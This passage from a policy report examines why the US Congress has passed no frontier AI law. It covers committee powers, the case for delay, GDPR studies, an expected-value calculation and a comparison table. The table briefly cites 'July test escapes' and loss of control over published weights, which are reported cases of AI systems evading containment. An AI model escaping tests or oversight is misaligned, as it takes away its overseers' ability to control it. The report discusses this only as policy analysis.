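Whether a new committee would speed anything up depends on its powers. Van Hollen's version would have left legislation to the existing committees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). It could have hired experts and questioned executives, but a chair could still have blocked a bill. The Senate tried something similar with Schumer's AI forums in 2023, which led to a 2024 roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation. No law on frontier AI followed. A committee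 that could write bills would be more useful, but other chairs would have more to lose from it for the same reason.

Van Hollen also backed a faster route to the Senate floor for bills with support from both parties. These bills would need a two-thirds majority to pass, which is more than the 60 votes that now end a debate. The main advantage is that the Senate could override a veto with the same majority.

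The dispute over committees could delay Democrats by some months in 2027, but a deal may be possible. Cruz hopes for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to match their proposals to the White House's March framework, though this could disappoint their voters. A narrow law on incident reports and audits therefore looks more likely in 2027 than a licensing requirement or a ban, particularly if Congress can attach it to a bill that Trump wants to sign.

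### The case for waiting

The delay may have been sensible. If the EU had quickly adopted the Commission's 2021 proposal, its law would have had no chapter on general-purpose models. Colorado replaced its AI law before enforcing it. Congress would find such mistakes harder to correct than Colorado did, because a bill to amend a law has to get past the same veto players as the original.

Rules can also help the companies they are meant to restrain. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the January hearing that "deep-pocketed" companies cope best with a patchwork of state laws. A demanding federal law could also favor large companies, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales.

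The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared investment in European and American technology startups before and after that date. It found that European startups made about 18% fewer deals a week than expected from the comparison with American ones. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store. It attributed the exit of about a third of them to the law and found that new apps arrived at half the previous rate.

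Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites reduced their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European users in the week after GDPR enforcement began. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share.

These results are a serious warning, but they have limits. Johnson and his colleagues found that the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although the effect on advertising suppliers lasted. The investment study covers only the first months and can't fully separate money that investors withdrew from money they delayed. Some of the lost apps may have depended on collecting data in ways the law was meant to stop. None of these figures measures the value of better privacy.

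The GDPR also applies to almost every business that handles Europeans' personal data, while the American frontier laws put their heavier duties on a few large companies. Evidence from the GDPR is therefore more relevant to the EU's high-risk rules, which cover many small firms, than to a law like SB 53.

A small calculation shows when waiting pays. Suppose a rule written today has a 40% chance of aiming at the wrong target, which would cost $5 billion before Congress fixed it. Another year of study would cut that chance to 10%:

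(0.40 − 0.10) × $5 billion = $1.5 billion

Waiting is worthwhile if the rule would prevent less than $1.5 billion of expected harm in that year. The rule would be worth adopting now if it reduced the chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe by just 0.075 percentage points. People will want to wait if they think the risk is negligible, but not if they think it is even a few percent.

The calculation also depends on legislators learning something during the year, which incident reports would help them do. Prudence is therefore a much better argument against early licences and bans than against reporting duties. Employees may still write less candidly if officials can read their records. Congress could limit the damage from a bad rule by making it expire after a few years unless members vote to renew it.

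### How well each explanation fits

Slow lawmaking, scarce expertise and industry lobbying affected California and the EU as well as Congress, so they explain late or incomplete laws better than they explain the absence of a law. In Congress, a bill also needs 60 votes in the Senate, a president hostile to regulation can veto it, and supporters of regulation disagree about whether it should override state laws. These obstacles reinforce each other, because a bill may have to override some state laws to win the Republican votes it needs, and doing so loses Democratic votes.

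| Explanation | Case that supports it best | Case that counts against it | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law moves slower than technology | July test escapes | EU rules for general-purpose models | Gaps in laws more than their absence |
| Early rules lack knowledge, late rules lack power | Superintelligence ban | June export order | Vague definitions; loss of control over published weights |
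| Many veto points and rival committees | FRONTIER Act | EU rules for general-purpose models | Much of the delay in Congress |
| Organised industry, scattered public | State laws, especially the SB 1047 veto | Failed attempts at preemption | Weaker laws more than the lack of a federal one |
| Competition with China | July employees' appeal | June export order | Resistance to pauses and bans |
| Weak expertise and disputed evidence | EU postponement of high-risk rules | July test escapes | Delay to technical rules, but not to reporting duties |
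| Voluntary and executive substitutes | White House accord | State laws built on voluntary frameworks | Possibly some loss of pressure since September 2026 |
| Dispute over a floor or a ceiling | Attempts at preemption | EU postponement of high-risk rules | Much of the failure to agree on a federal bill |
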